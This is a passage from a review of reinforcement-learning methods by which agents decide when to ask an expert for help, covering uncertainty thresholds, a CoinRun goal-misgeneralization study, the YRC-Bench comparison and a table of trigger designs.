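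*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving agent that asks for advice when either its epistemic or its aleatoric uncertainty is high. Epistemic uncertainty should be high on an unfamiliar road layout, and aleatoric uncertainty at a junction with a blocked view, even if the agent has often been in similar situations. The thresholds adapt to recent uncertainty values so that the agent keeps asking throughout training. But as with Never Give Up's running average, a long stretch of unfamiliar road could raise the threshold until the agent stopped asking.

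### Asking after the mistake

A signal is of little use if it rises only after the agent has failed. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found this problem in CoinRun, a platform game. During training, the coin is always at the far right of the level. In the test, it is placed randomly, and an agent trained on the original levels runs past it to the right-hand wall. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

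The agent could ask an expert trained on the test levels for help. Trinh and colleagues first tried signals based on the agent's confidence in its action, with thresholds taken from training. Asking for help improved the agent's results, but it made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level.

They then tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns to map familiar observations close to a single point and measures novelty as distance from that point. It worked better than the confidence signals, particularly when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. But it did no better than asking for help at random equally often. Random requests probably help because many come early in the level, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin.

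To find out what a good trigger could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two triggers directly on the test levels. With the trigger given the image, the agent asked for help 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the trigger given only the agent's internal features, it asked 6.1 per cent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 per cent when it was absent, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't represent the coin. If so, no count based on those features could make the agent ask for help at the coin, whether or not the count restarted each episode.

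An episodic count of map positions, which wasn't tested, would probably produce nearly the opposite pattern from the confidence signals. The agent runs through most of the level once, so the count would stay low until the agent was stuck at the wall. The agent would therefore ask for help almost everywhere, and only for that reason would it ask in time to get the coin.

### A benchmark for asking

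A larger comparison gave results similar to those from CoinRun, which is a single game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced YRC-Bench, where YRC stands for "yield and request control", and compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. In each, a novice that has mastered its training tasks faces different ones with an expert available. The novice has never practised with the expert, so it has to choose in advance a rule for asking for help.

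The score is the environment's reward minus a penalty for each step on which the expert acts. Danesh and colleagues averaged results over a range of penalties. At the highest penalty, a novice that handed the whole task to the expert would score about zero. They chose thresholds without the expert by simulating the test, with a weaker version of the novice as the student and the novice itself as the expert.

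No method was best in more than three environments, and random asking again did surprisingly well. Signals based on the novice's confidence in its actions beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. This is weak evidence against novelty as a signal, because the researchers used Deep SVDD with its default settings. They also describe its rule backwards in their appendix, with the novice asking for help when the anomaly score is low. This is probably a slip in the text, but the same error in the code would help explain the detector's poor results. In 10 environments, triggers trained directly on the test tasks did much better than the best ordinary method, so there was considerable room for improvement.

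Letting the agent decide when to ask for help may not work either. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) reports that language models given the choice of when to call an adviser rarely did so without training to encourage it.

### What nobody has compared

No published study appears to have compared an episodic trigger with a lifelong one on the same task. The table lists what the main experiments used.

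| Study | History behind the signal | Restarts each episode? | Did requests come where the agent would have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da Silva and colleagues | All visits | Only the limit of one request per state | Not measured |
| İlhan and colleagues, state novelty | Data on which the policy trained | No | Not measured |
| Ilhan and colleagues, advice novelty | States where the teacher gave advice | No | Not measured |
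| Biré and colleagues | All expert demonstrations | No | Often, but sometimes after a crash |
| Singi and colleagues | Returns from all of training | No | Often, near traps and in ambiguous places |
| Trinh and colleagues | Training on the original levels, then fixed | No | Confidence signals mostly came too late |
| Danesh and colleagues | Training on the original tasks, then fixed | No | Not measured directly |

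Da Silva and colleagues' limit is the only part of these triggers that restarts, and they didn't test the players without it. *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024) uses "episodic" in a different sense, for an agent that asks for demonstrations of whole episodes. The agent chooses them by how far off its value predictions were during its own attempts, but those predictions come from all of training. It reached expert-level performance faster than four alternatives and took less of the human experts' time. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* tests bonuses that restart each episode, but only for exploration.

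Some of these environments would be a poor test of an episodic trigger. GridWorld's layout never changes, so restarting the count each episode could only add requests about a maze the student already knows. The video games in YRC-Bench are more suitable because they generate new levels. But the triggers that Danesh and colleagues define depend only on the current state and the novice's response to it. They don't record the expert's earlier answers, so a novice that returns to a state a moment after getting help is just as likely to ask again.
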